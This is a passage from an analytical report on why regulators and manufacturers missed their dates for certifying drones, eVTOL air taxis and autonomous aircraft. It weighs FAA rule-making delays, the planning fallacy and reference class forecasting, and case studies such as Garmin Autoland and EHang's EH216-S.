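About three-fifths of the time went into preparing the proposal. Some of that was unavoidable, because the rule creates or amends 13 parts of the federal aviation regulations and the FAA wrote it with the Transportation Security Administration. The agency also stopped in May 2023 to ask the public how drones should avoid one another. Even so, 41 months is a long time to spend turning a committee's recommendations into a draft. Most of the delay with Part 107 also came before the FAA published anything.

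Congress set the deadline for the final rule at 16 months after the proposal, so the FAA's delay in publishing the proposal also pushed back the final deadline, to 7 December 2026. If the FAA had published on time, in September 2024, the final rule would have been due in January 2026. A rule issued on 7 December 2026 would meet the legal deadline but still be nearly 11 months behind the timetable that Congress set out.

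Under the president's deadline, the FAA had less than six months after publishing the proposal to collect comments, answer them, revise the text and get it through White House review. Part 107, which covered simpler flights, had taken 16 months to go through the same steps.

### Who gives way

The most contested question in Part 108 is which aircraft must give way. Under Part 107, drones yield to all other aircraft. The new proposal would give a drone the right of way over a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting its position through ADS-B or an approved alternative. Such an aircraft would still have priority around busy airports, during take-off and landing at any airport or heliport, and over the most densely populated areas.

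Under the FAA's proposal, delivery drones would need equipment to detect aircraft without transmitters only around busy airports and over the densest populations. Elsewhere, the pilot of a crop duster with no transmitter, working at 100 feet over empty farmland, would have to spot a drone and turn away from it. CSIS criticises this approach because population density indicates how much harm a falling drone could do, but is a poor guide to its chance of hitting another aircraft. Low-flying crop dusters are most common where few people live.

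Owners of older aircraft have practical reasons to object. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a standard transmitter. Some pilots fear the authorities would use the broadcasts to catch them breaking noise rules. General aviation groups think drone operators, as the newcomers, should carry the equipment needed to avoid other aircraft.

Drone makers have practical objections too. Cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, and microphones pick up wind and road traffic. Extra sensors make a drone heavier and therefore more dangerous in a collision. Drones cannot easily broadcast their positions to pilots either, because the FAA generally bars them from transmitting on ADS-B, for fear that large numbers of them would overload its frequencies.

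The FAA refused requests for more time to comment on the proposal and closed the docket in October 2025, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Reopens BVLOS Comment Period, Raising Fresh Questions About Process*. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed right of way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). On 28 January 2026, the agency reopened comments on that subject only, for two weeks.

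The FAA's questions in January suggest that it published the proposal before settling an important detail. Under the proposal, pilots without ADS-B could keep their priority by carrying a cheap portable transmitter, but the FAA was now asking whether any suitable device existed and how soon manufacturers could supply one. It had already written a standard for a simpler beacon that aircraft exempt from ADS-B could carry, but no manufacturer has made one, partly because of the cost.

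DroneXL, a trade news site, blames the delay on the right-of-way dispute, not "bureaucratic drift". The dates only partly support this. Even if the dispute caused all of the delay since the first comment period closed, that would be about 14 of the 66 months since the committee started work. It probably caused less, since the FAA had other comments to answer and White House review takes time for any large rule.

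The dispute over right of way may also have slowed the drafting. In 2022 the advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without transmitters give way to drones. The FAA told GAO that this did not account for the limitations of unequipped aircraft, or for police and military aircraft that switch their transmitters off on sensitive missions. The agency then proposed much the same rule, with more exceptions. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 41 months of drafting, so we don't know how much of that time was spent on right of way.

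The argument that rule-making is slow will continue after Part 108, because the FAA's long-term plan is for an airspace in which all aircraft share their positions electronically, with the first parts working by about 2035. GAO found that the agency had not decided who would do what to achieve this. The FAA's roadmap shows work on detect and avoid continuing until 2030 but lists no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said that they had few resources for this work and had put them into the BVLOS rule and waivers. The Department of Transportation accepted GAO's recommendation to set out roles, costs and technical milestones.

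### After the 737 MAX

Certification also slowed for aircraft that carry pilots, and those delays cannot be due to autonomy. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people and exposed serious weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that required closer supervision of safety-critical systems on airliners and discouraged manufacturers from pressuring certification staff.

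The law affects how much work the FAA can leave to company employees acting on its behalf. Suppose these employees check 90 per cent of the evidence on a project and FAA engineers check the rest. If the FAA takes back 10 per cent of the total, its workload doubles, even though the employees still check 80 per cent. A fairly small loss of trust can therefore cause a long queue if the agency does not hire more engineers.

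Lynch and Buyck (2024) report in *New Realities of Certification* that Gulfstream, Bell and Dassault were certifying new aircraft when regulators changed their processes. Two business jets, the Gulfstream G700 and Dassault's Falcon 6X, were late but had their certificates by the spring of 2024. But Bell's 525 helicopter did not. After a fatal test crash in 2016 and a year's pause, Bell's chief executive said the company was on track for certification in 2018. More than seven years later, the helicopter still had not been certified.

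The 525 is an imperfect example, because one crashed and its electronic flight controls were new to civil helicopters. Many of the people Head interviewed for *Tracking the helicopter certification slowdown* also thought the trouble had started before the MAX, when the FAA began losing experienced specialists. An expert panel set up under the 2020 law found that the agency could not hire and keep enough qualified engineers, partly because industry paid better. In 2023 an American manufacturers' association reported that 40 per cent of the FAA's certification engineers had less than three years' experience of the work there.

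Inexperienced engineers may be slower because they ask for more evidence when unsure, and people in the industry told Head that managers had become less willing to overrule these engineers since the MAX. The FAA replied that many recruits have long industry experience and that senior colleagues review their work. Manufacturers have an interest in blaming the agency, but the expert panel, which did not work for them, made findings on staffing that support their complaint.

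Slow approval can also make flying less safe. One American helicopter operator had to keep using older autopilot software after European operators had received an approved upgrade that corrected an undesirable response in turbulence.

None of this can explain the earliest missed dates, because the first MAX crash was in October 2018, three years after Congress's deadline for integrating drones. The crash could have delayed the air taxis, whose makers were asking for much of the same engineers' attention. According to Head, eVTOL projects have themselves drawn experienced staff away from helicopters.

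### The air taxis change category

The FAA also took a long time to decide how to classify air taxis. Most of the leading American designs take off vertically and then fly on wings. The agency had defined a category for such aircraft, called powered-lift, more than 20 years earlier, but had never written airworthiness standards or operating rules for it. From 2018 to 2022, its staff debated whether to use this category or treat the air taxis as aeroplanes.

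In April 2022 the FAA chose the powered-lift category. This surprised manufacturers, who had expected the aeroplane category because of what agency executives had told them, according to Smart Cities Dive. In 2023 the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA had made limited progress for over four years and that internal disagreement had delayed its rule-making. The FAA disputed the office's account of its internal discussions but accepted its recommendations.

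The change of category affected more than the aircraft's design, because air taxis now needed rules for training their pilots and operating them as powered-lift. The FAA proposed temporary rules in June 2023, 14 months after the change, and issued the final version in October 2024. Part 107 had also taken 16 months from proposal to final rule.

The FAA was also late with its policy on how safe winged eVTOLs must be, including the targets that determine how much redundancy they need. It published a draft in mid-2024 and expected to finish the policy by the end of 2025, but then postponed it to mid-2026, Head reports in *FAA delays release of safety continuum for eVTOL aircraft*. Companies therefore had to design expensive hardware against a draft, without knowing how closely the American targets would match Europe's.

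These delays probably slowed Joby, but they do not explain all of its lateness. The operating rules have existed since October 2024, but Joby still had no type certificate at the start of December 2026. Vertical Aerospace's lead regulator is Britain's, so it did not have to wait for the FAA to choose a category for its first certificate, yet its target date has still slipped by five years.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in September 2025 that under his agency's normal certification process "we'd be here another 10 years before we actually certified one". Bedford was promoting the pilot programme that now lets these aircraft fly some missions before certification, so he had a reason to make the usual route sound slow. He also called the engineering "almost incomprehensible", which suggests he did not think paperwork was the only difficulty.

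In September 2026 a US House committee approved a bill meant to make this process more predictable. According to *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA would have 180 days after enactment to publish a plan covering issue papers, industry standards and stable certification policy. Within 270 days it would have to publish expected time ranges for major steps, such as special conditions and proposed means of compliance. It would also have to update its guidance on delegating work to companies. A Senate committee advanced its own version in July, but neither bill is law.

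The time ranges would not be binding, and the FAA has missed many binding deadlines. They may be most useful to forecasters. An applicant could compare its schedule with the agency's published range, and outsiders could check how often the FAA kept to it. The bill has no provisions specific to AI. It calls for unmanned aircraft to have a level of safety "comparable" to that of crewed aircraft on similar missions, but it does not define the term or set a numerical target.

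### The regulators' reply

The FAA says it learned early that drones had to enter the airspace in stages, which it calls a "crawl-walk-run approach". Small operations come first, and their data help the agency write the rules. Regulators who write detailed rules before anybody has used the technology may set the wrong standard, and manufacturers would have to build to it for years.

Regulators writing a BVLOS rule in 2015 could well have made that mistake. The detect-and-avoid standard then under development was for large drones flying under instrument rules, and its radar would have been too heavy for most parcel drones. The FAA later watched delivery companies around Dallas share their planned routes through private traffic-management services. It concluded that the industry could run much of the traffic management itself, and used this experience in writing the Part 108 proposal.

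Frequent rule changes also cause problems. EASA amended its helicopter requirements six times in five years, and Airbus told Head that the resulting differences from the American rules could make it harder to agree the requirements for new projects. A manufacturer that sells on both sides of the Atlantic may prefer an old rule that Europe and the United States share to a newer one that only Europe has adopted.

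The FAA's claim that it was gathering experience in the meantime is weaker. In 2014 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not know whether drone operators were reporting all their incidents. The FAA had also spent nearly two years asking the Defense Department, the largest user of drones, for more detailed operating data.

The agency has since run far larger trials, including its BEYOND programme, which recorded 48,383 BVLOS flights by the end of its first phase in 2024. But Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that auditors found too little variety in the programme's participants and missions, and that turnover among FAA programme managers had made it less effective. Thousands of similar flights by the same few operators can show that one kind of delivery works, but they help the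 FAA much less in writing a rule for other operators.

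## The case that the forecasts were never realistic

The fourth explanation is that the delay was fairly ordinary and the predictions were bad. Slow rule-making is a poor excuse for a missed date if the forecaster could have expected it. By 2021, when several air-taxi makers promised certificates within about three years, the FAA had already missed most of Congress's drone deadlines, and other unusual aircraft had waited a decade or more for approval.

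A date can be unrealistic because whoever set it ignored a missing standard or a slow regulator, so this explanation overlaps with the others. It conflicts with them in implying that autonomy has not caused an exceptional delay if aircraft with pilots run just as late.

### Why people underestimate their own projects

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own work will take even when they know that similar work has usually run late. A planner typically adds up the time for each step they can foresee. This leaves out the illness, failed test or rule change that nobody can name in advance, although something of the kind nearly always happens.

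Their paper reported no experiment on completion times, but Kahneman later described a case from his own work. In the 1970s he belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they needed another 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert, whose own guess was in the same range, recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

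Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the effect in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students who were completing honours theses when they expected to finish. The students predicted 34 days on average but took more than 55, a slip ratio of 1.6. They had also given a date on the assumption that everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished even by that date.

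In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while predicting. About three-quarters of their thoughts were about future plans, and only 7 per cent were about their own past experience. When the researchers made students connect past assignments to the present one, 60 per cent finished by their predicted date, compared with 29 per cent of those not told to do so. People did not underestimate how long *other* people would take.

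*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) found the same pattern in much larger projects. It compared forecast and actual costs for 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28 per cent, and 45 per cent for rail. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Honest mistakes should have become rarer over that time, so the researchers concluded that promoters were often misrepresenting costs to get their projects approved.

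Reference class forecasting uses records like these to correct new plans. The forecaster picks similar past projects, finds how far each overran, and adjusts the new plan to match. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes an early use on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had a base estimate of £255 million and added a quarter for contingencies, which brought it to about £320 million. An extra 40 per cent would have covered the overrun on half of earlier rail projects, and an extra 57 per cent would have covered it on four out of five. To be 80 per cent confident of staying within budget, the planners therefore needed £400 million.

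### Five aircraft with pilots

Flyvbjerg's records are about money, so forecasting when an aircraft will be certified requires a separate record of aircraft programmes. All five aircraft below carry pilots. The wait runs from each programme's launch, and plans that gave only a year again count as 31 December of that year. Most of the plans gave a date for first deliveries, which follow certification, so the figures slightly understate the delays.

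| Aircraft | Main novelty | Launched | Planned for | Certified | Slip in years | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AW609 | Civil tiltrotor | Nov 1996 | About 2001 | Not yet | More than 24.9 | More than 5.8 |
| Bell 525 | Electronic flight controls in a civil helicopter | Feb 2012 | 2017 | Not yet | More than 8.9 | More than 2.5 |
| Boeing 787 | Composite airframe, more electrical systems | Apr 2004 | May 2008 | Aug 2011 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
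| Gulfstream G700 | Little; a larger relative of an existing jet | Oct 2019 | 2022 | Mar 2024 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Dassault Falcon 6X | Little | Feb 2018 | 2022 | Aug 2023 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The median ratio is 1.8. Unlike an average, it is already fixed, because both unfinished aircraft are above it and can only go higher.

Five aircraft are a small sample, and choosing different ones would change the answer. Adding the original Boeing 777, which reached its first airline in May 1995 as planned, would lower the median to 1.6. The Falcon 6X looks punctual partly because its schedule is counted from its own launch. Dassault had launched a very similar jet, the 5X, in 2013 for delivery in 2017, but cancelled it because of engine trouble. Counting from the 5X's launch, the ratio is about 2.3.

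The two ordinary business jets were at most about a year late, even though, as Lynch and Buyck reported, regulators changed their processes while both were in certification. The two rotorcraft are the better guide to air taxis. A tiltrotor takes off like a helicopter and swings its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane, much as Joby's aircraft does. The FAA's October 2024 criteria for the AW609 combine rules for small aeroplanes, airliners and large helicopters with new ones, which the agency wrote because no existing standard covered the change from vertical to forward flight.

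Bell and Boeing launched the AW609, a civil tiltrotor that now belongs to Leonardo of Italy. The US Marine Corps was already flying a much larger military tiltrotor while the AW609's certification dragged on. One prototype crashed in 2015, killing both pilots. In spring 2023 Leonardo told journalists to expect FAA certification by the end of that year, according to RotorHub's *The legacy and future of Leonardo's AW609*. POWER UP Magazine's *The AW609* reports that Leonardo later stopped forecasting a certification date. In February 2026 the aircraft was still in certification testing and Leonardo was aiming for service in 2027, according to AIN's *Leonardo Planning for AW609 Tiltrotor To Enter Service in 2027* (2026).

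Bell's 2017 date for the 525 was already a revised one, so the ratio of 2.5 understates Bell's error. Its later forecasts covered much shorter periods and were still wrong. FlightGlobal reported that Bell planned to give the FAA all its certification evidence by mid-2021. AIR International (2024) quoted a Bell official who saw a "perfect line of sight" to the certificate because only five sets of FAA tests remained that year. *Bell has 'never been closer' to 525 certification* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in March 2026 Bell had finished the required flight tests, had two laboratory tests left and hoped to certify the helicopter within the year. It was still uncertified in August, according to Australian Flying's *Relentless out in the cold as certification nears* (2026), and Bell had announced no certificate by the start of December.

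A short list of remaining tests is evidently a poor guide to how long they will take. The same caution applies to Joby, which had done 83 per cent of its own work on the fourth of the FAA's five certification stages by 30 October, according to Moadel (2026) in *Joby Gains 4% on Revenue Beat and Raised Outlook*.

### Applying the record to an air taxi

Vertical Aerospace makes the best worked example because it has always given a date for the certificate itself. In June 2021 it expected to have one in 2024, which allowed about 3.5 years:

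3.5 years × 1.8 = 6.3 years, or late 2027

With the Bell 525's ratio of 2.5, the wait would be nearly nine years, and certification would come in the spring of 2030. Vertical's current target of 2029 falls between the two estimates. Adjusting the company's first plan using only the record of other aircraft would have given a date much closer to that target than Vertical's original forecast.

The calculation uses hindsight, since the two business jets had no certificates in June 2021. But the other three aircraft were enough, because their median could not have ended up below 1.8. The 787 had finished at 1.8, the AW609 had already passed 4, and the 525 stood at 1.6 and was still rising.

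The same correction is too small for Joby. In July 2021 the company expected certification at the end of 2023, 29 months later. Multiplying those 29 months by 1.8 gives December 2025. That was a year ago and Joby still has no certificate, so the ratio for its forecast is already more than 2.2. The class median may therefore be too low for eVTOLs, which have new propulsion as well as an unfamiliar layout.

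Vertical's revisions also show that it learned little from each delay. According to FLYING's *Delays Plague Vertical Aerospace eVTOL Certification*, the company moved its certification date to 2025 in April 2022, and to 2026 in May 2023. Each new date was a little under four years away. In December 2026, certification is still three years away. Founder Stephen Fitzpatrick admitted that he "didn't know about certification" when he started the company in 2017.

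In 2023 he blamed the second postponement on the lack of agreement with regulators about means of compliance, and predicted that his competitors would have to correct their timelines too. He was right about his competitors but misjudged his own new date, as the students in Buehler and colleagues' study had misjudged theirs.

### Who gains from an early date

The planning fallacy is an honest error, but many aviation forecasters also had reasons to name an early date. Joby went public in August 2021 by merging with Reinvent Technology Partners, a special purpose acquisition company, which is a listed shell that raises money and then looks for a business to merge with. The shell's shareholders vote on the deal and can take their money back, so the business has to look attractive when they vote.

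Joby Aviation announced a 2024 start for passenger service on the same day as its merger with Reinvent Technology Partners. A week before the merger vote, its executive chairman, Paul Sciarra, told investors that he had a "high level of confidence" in certification at the end of 2023. According to Reinvent's *IPO Edge Fireside Chat Transcript* (2021), he thought the remaining work was mainly programme management because the FAA had agreed which tests the aircraft must pass, and the technical and regulatory questions were largely settled. Nine months later, the FAA moved air taxis into another category, and Joby had to revise that agreement.

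By contrast, in the legal notice of an investor presentation from eight weeks before Sciarra's talk, Joby Aviation (2021) called all financial projections, estimates and targets "necessarily speculative" and warned that they became less certain the further ahead they extended. By February 2022, Joby Aviation (2022) gave 2024 as the date for its type certificate, so the date had slipped by up to a year within seven months of the talk.

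The legal notice let Joby give the public a confident date while telling anyone who read the small print not to rely on it. This does not prove that anybody at Joby disbelieved the forecast, because lawyers put similar wording on nearly every presentation of this kind, including those whose forecasts come true.

The merger pitch also forecast $2 billion of revenue in 2026, according to Wccftech's *Joby Aviation To Merge With Reinvent Technology (RTP)*. Joby now expects $135 million to $140 million, and Moadel reports that most of its latest quarter's revenue came from Blade, a passenger business it had bought. Joby still has $2.2 billion in cash and short-term investments. A start-up that had planned for eight years might have been more accurate, but it would have had much more trouble raising the money.

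Fundraising cannot explain every missed date. On 5 August 2026, Joby Aviation's *Joby Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) still gave 2026 as the target for its first passengers under the federal pilot programme. Ryan (2026) reports in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* that the company had moved the target to 2027 by 4 November. It would be awkward for a company to invent a target that would publicly fail within five months, so optimism seems the likelier cause.

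Companies can also make a delay look smaller by changing what they forecast. In 2023, Archer, another Californian manufacturer, still gave late 2024 as its certification date. In November 2026 it had yet to make its first piloted transition from vertical to forward flight. Its chief executive now talks instead about the easier goal of being the first passenger in 2027, under a market survey certificate, which gives limited permission to demonstrate an aircraft before certification. Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Grants First eVTOL Market Survey Certificate to BETA Technologies* that the first such certificate for an eVTOL came only in October.

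Legislators have different reasons for setting unrealistic dates. Congress sets a deadline to make an agency act, and an easy deadline would put less pressure on it. Members who vote for an impossible date face almost no consequences when the agency misses it, and they can blame the agency.

Regulators can repeat other people's optimistic forecasts even when they have nothing to gain from them. EASA took the dates in both its AI roadmaps largely from industry, and the second roadmap describes why an agency might have to. Its staff do not develop AI themselves, so they risk knowing less about it than the companies they regulate. EASA proposed training and partnerships with industry to close the gap. These should improve its engineers' understanding of the technology, but the partners' schedules will still be optimistic. EASA's own files are a better source for dates because they show how long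 earlier applicants expected to take and how long they took.

### Forecasters with nothing to sell

Some outsiders made better forecasts. In 2023, FLYING's reporter wrote that the first eVTOL certificate was at least a few years away, while Archer was promising one by the end of 2024. He had noticed that several companies had already postponed their dates and that the American rules were unsettled. His forecast was vague, but it has held for more than three years.

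In 2025 David Ison, a researcher and an aviation planner for Washington State, thought an American eVTOL certificate was unlikely before 2027 and suggested 2028 to 2030, according to Revolution.Aero's *'US air taxi certification likely pushed to 2027'*. He based his forecast on the government's schedule instead of the companies'. The FAA was still running tests for its guidance on landing sites and did not expect to publish it until mid-2027. The FAA replied that this work was separate from certifying aircraft. Ison's forecast has been right so far, but the landing-site guidance may have had little to do with the delay.

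The analyst Michael Barnard used reference class forecasting, with the AW609 among his comparisons. Developments Today reports that he gave a 20 to 30 per cent chance that at least one eVTOL company would be certified by 2027, and thought 2028 more likely. His forecast is still open but looks reasonable, because Joby does not expect to finish preparing for the FAA's own flight tests until mid-2027.

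These examples are not a fair comparison of insiders and outsiders, because pessimists who were wrong about other aircraft are easy to forget, and predicting "later than the company says" is usually right in this industry. Predicting how much later takes more skill, and neither Ison nor Barnard has yet been tested on that.

### Whether removing the pilot made the forecasts worse

Comparing the delays for piloted air taxis and pilotless aircraft is a simple test of the fourth explanation. If certification slipped about as much for both, removing the pilot explains less of the delay than people suppose.

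The evidence so far leans that way. Vertical's ratio will be 2.4 if it meets its present target, and the ratio for Joby's certificate forecast has passed 2.2. Both companies' aircraft have a pilot in the cockpit. Amazon's pilotless delivery service had a ratio of 1.8, the same as the Boeing 787. The industry's forecast for autonomous airliners now implies a ratio of 1.9 or more, though that compares one prediction with another.

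Wisk's pilotless aircraft has the worst score of the air taxis, at more than 2.9, but its forecast dates from 2018 and allowed only three years, as a best case. Wisk's forecast scored about 1.9 when it was as old as Joby's 2021 forecast of passenger service is now. Joby's score is lower, at more than 1.4, almost entirely because Joby allowed itself nearly four years instead of three.

The main objection to this test is that most pilotless programmes have not reached the stages where the long slips happen. Bell and Leonardo lost years after their aircraft were flying well, while they produced evidence for the regulator and waited for it to finish its checks. No American maker of a pilotless passenger aircraft has announced that FAA pilots have begun flight tests for its certificate. These programmes may look no worse than the piloted ones only because the hardest part of their certification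 has not started.

The Boston autonomy company Merlin gives some idea of how far autonomous aircraft are from certification. New Zealand's regulator approved Merlin as a design organisation in August 2026, according to AirPro News' *Merlin Inc Earns New Zealand Part 146 Design Organization Certificate* (2026). Vertical received a broadly similar British approval in March 2023 and expects its type certificate more than six years later. Merlin's task is different because it doesn't have to certify a new airframe but does have to replace what the pilot does.

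The reference class also does not show why aircraft run late. According to Osborne's *Regulatory Challenges Pace AW609's Push Toward Certification*, US government shutdowns and staff turnover at the FAA slowed the AW609, which are the kind of delays the third explanation describes. A ratio of 1.8 combines delays from slow regulators, engineering trouble and money problems in whatever mixture past programmes had them. That is enough to correct a forecast, but a government could not use it to judge whether hiring more certification engineers would help.

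### The defence of ambitious dates

EASA has argued that its first, aggressive timetable was useful even though it was wrong, because it made the agency write guidance early. This argument has some merit. The Level 1 paper was ready the month Daedalean applied for approval of its traffic detector. Designers need to know what evidence to collect years before they finish, and by May 2023 EASA was already applying its first papers to certification projects through special conditions. If EASA had timed its guidance to a realistic approval date, those applicants would have had much less to work from.

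But the argument justifies an early deadline for EASA's own work, which the agency largely controls, not a public forecast of when industry will build an autonomous airliner. EASA called the 2035 date for single-pilot airliners a prediction, and a prediction is useful only if it is roughly right. Pilots planning their careers and investors choosing between start-ups gain nothing from early guidance, but they may act on the published date.

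The agency could have published both dates in 2020. Its staff could have worked towards guidance by 2021, in case the first applicants were quick, while the same roadmap warned that new kinds of aircraft often take about twice as long as their makers expect.

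## Cases that test the four explanations

All four explanations fit most of the missed dates, so more examples of late aircraft would not show which is right. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more useful. If the methods of proof were the problem, regulators should have approved conventional software but not trained networks. If nothing could replace the pilot, regulators should have approved machines only for jobs they can do completely. If rule-makers were slow, similar aircraft should have entered service years earlier under a more willing regulator. If the forecasts were biased, programmes should have missed their early dates under every regulator.

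Four cases help test the explanations: an emergency landing system, a Chinese air taxi, delivery drones, and a European plan to let one airline pilot sleep while the other flies.

### An emergency landing without a pilot

Garmin, an American avionics maker, sells a system called Autoland for small aeroplanes that a single pilot can fly. A passenger with no flying training can start it by pressing a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on distance, fuel, weather and runway length. It then announces the emergency over the radio, lands and brakes to a stop.

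Garmin unveiled Autoland in October 2019, and the FAA first approved it in 2020, for a single-engined turboprop made by Piper. According to King Air Magazine, Autoland won that year's Collier Trophy, a leading American aviation prize, as the first certified system of its kind. Approval looked quick partly because Garmin had done years of engineering before it told the public. Announcing so late also let the company avoid making an early forecast that it could miss.

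The FAA has since approved Autoland for more types of aircraft. Comoglio's *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland For Epic E1000 AX Turboprop* (2026) reports that the latest approval, dated 30 September 2026, activated the system on aircraft customers already had.

The FAA accepted Autoland, which decides where and how to land, while parcel drones still needed a waiver to fly out of sight. The main reason is that Autoland acts only when the alternative is probably a crash. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study of airline crews for EASA, puts the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation in commercial pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. Suppose that this is the rate per flight hour, that a lone pilot's collapse always causes a crash without Autoland, and that Autoland fails in one emergency out of 100. The chance of a collapse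 followed by a failed landing is then one in 100 million per hour, a hundredth of the risk without the system. If the same system made every landing for an aircraft with no pilot, one flight in 100 would crash.

The calculation assumes that the pilot and the system fail independently. A fire that filled the cockpit with smoke and cut electrical power could disable both. Autoland might also take over from a healthy pilot by mistake, but the pilot can switch it off.

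Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, more than five years after the first approval. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that a twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had fitted Autoland ten months earlier. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, both pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quoted an FAA statement that the pilot had lost contact with controllers, which wrongly suggested that the crew had passed out.

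The flight is therefore good evidence that, outside a test programme, Autoland can reach a suitable runway and land. It is weaker evidence about what happens when nobody can intervene, because two qualified people were at the controls.

This case counts against the first and third explanations in their broad forms. The FAA had a way to approve a machine that makes a landing decision, as long as engineers could specify the task and write conventional code for it, and it approved Autoland without a new set of operating rules. The case fits the second explanation better. Autoland replaces the pilot only for the end of one flight. Controllers move other aircraft out of its way, and it cannot follow their spoken instructions, so a busy airport could not operate if every arrival behaved like that.

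### A certified air taxi that cannot sell tickets

In January 2016 EHang, a Guangzhou company, showed a one-seat pilotless aircraft at a trade fair in Las Vegas and said it hoped to start sales that year. EHang received its first type certificate in October 2023, for a different, two-seat aircraft, the EH216-S. If the 2016 forecast meant an aircraft that customers could legally fly in, it was nearly seven years late, with a slip ratio of almost 8.

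The formal process was much faster. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) accepted EHang's application on 19 January 2021 and issued special conditions for the aircraft on 9 February 2022. Both dates come from *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022), a paper that China submitted to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. EHang announced the certificate on 13 October 2023, 33 months after the application. The CAAC took less than 13 months to write a complete set of requirements for an aircraft that fitted no existing category, whereas FAA staff spent about four years debating which category air taxis belonged in. The comparison somewhat favours the CAAC, because its conditions covered a single small design.

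The EH216-S barely meets this report's definition of autonomous, because it follows a flight plan while a ground crew monitors it. By that definition, a regulator has certified an autonomous passenger aircraft. No American or European regulator has done so, which is what people mean when they say it has never happened.

It is harder to judge how much the certificate proves. The Chinese conditions use the FAA's wording for airliners, requiring catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and never to result from a single failure. But the clause sets no maximum probability, and the FAA allows a much higher one for light aeroplanes than for airliners.

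The CAAC based its conditions on the risk of the intended operation. They apply to an electric aircraft weighing less than 650 kilograms with at most two seats. Its flight control must not depend on the radio link, and it has to detect terrain, obstacles, weather beyond its limits and other unmanned aircraft. The list does not include crewed aircraft, which makes sense mainly if the authorities keep crewed aircraft away from the routes.

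Most of the publicly available safety evidence consists of totals. EHang told reporters that certification had covered more than 500 items across components, equipment and the whole aircraft, according to AIN's *China Issues World's First eVTOL Aircraft Type Certificate* (2023). The CAAC had also allowed extensive flight testing at several sites, including public demonstrations with passengers.

By August 2026 the company was claiming nearly 100,000 safe flights for the EH216 series. If each lasted ten minutes, that is about 17,000 hours. Having no serious accident in that time supports 95 per cent confidence only that such accidents happen less than once in about 5,600 hours. The total also combines different models and presumably different software versions. The record is respectable for a new aircraft, but it provides almost no evidence about failures as rare as one in a million hours.

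The certificate did not lead to a commercial service. The flights reported in Flying's *EHang Makes World's First Commercial Electric Air Taxi Flight* were free demonstrations in Guangzhou and Hefei, with government officials among the passengers. According to EVMagz, the CAAC gave operating certificates in 2025 to an EHang subsidiary and a joint venture for sightseeing and city tours at sites in those two cities. AviTrader (2025) reported that EHang was the first eVTOL company with full regulatory certification.

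Even so, the operator in Hefei could not sell tickets to the public. Wu (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, a report for China's National Business Daily, found that the operator's centre in a city park was still in trial operation in July 2026. EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, told investors the next month that a serious accident in late June had delayed the final approval. The accident involved a piloted light sport aeroplane that had no direct connection with EHang. EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

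Hu said that neither technology nor safety was to blame. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since EHang's shares had lost almost 60 per cent of their value in 2026. But Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) also reports that regulators had become more cautious about the whole low-altitude industry since the end of June. In September, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan, 2026) still described commercial flights as a future plan, after more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei. By then EHang had been waiting almost 35 months since receiving its type certificate, longer than it had taken to get the certificate.

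EHang has responded by seeking approval abroad. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes an "indefinite regulatory stall" in China. The company also promotes a "Fast Track" programme that it says could cut approval in other countries from years to months. Sri Lanka was the first to join. On 11 November 2026 its government approved test flights, and its aviation minister and his deputy took a short flight in Colombo, according to Xinhua's *Sri Lanka licenses Chinese manufacturer to test pilotless air taxi service* (2026). EHang would need much more than this approval to sell tickets there.

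The regulator determined the pace throughout. It certified the aircraft quickly once it had decided to, then held up the service after an accident that gave no evidence about how well the EH216-S flies. This supports the third explanation, although the complaint differs from the usual American one, because the CAAC wrote its technical requirements promptly but hesitated to let the public buy seats. The case also weakens the claim that nothing could replace the pilot, at least on short fixed routes in good conditions. It doesn't show whether the EH216-S would meet a Western safety target, because EHang has not published the analysis needed to tell.

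### Parcels instead of passengers

Zipline, an American company, began delivering blood by drone to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016 and passed a million deliveries in April 2024. Wing, owned by Google's parent company, became the first drone operator with an American air carrier certificate in 2019. At both companies, software flies the drones beyond the operator's sight, and people on the ground supervise many aircraft. Neither had to wait for a general rule on such flights.

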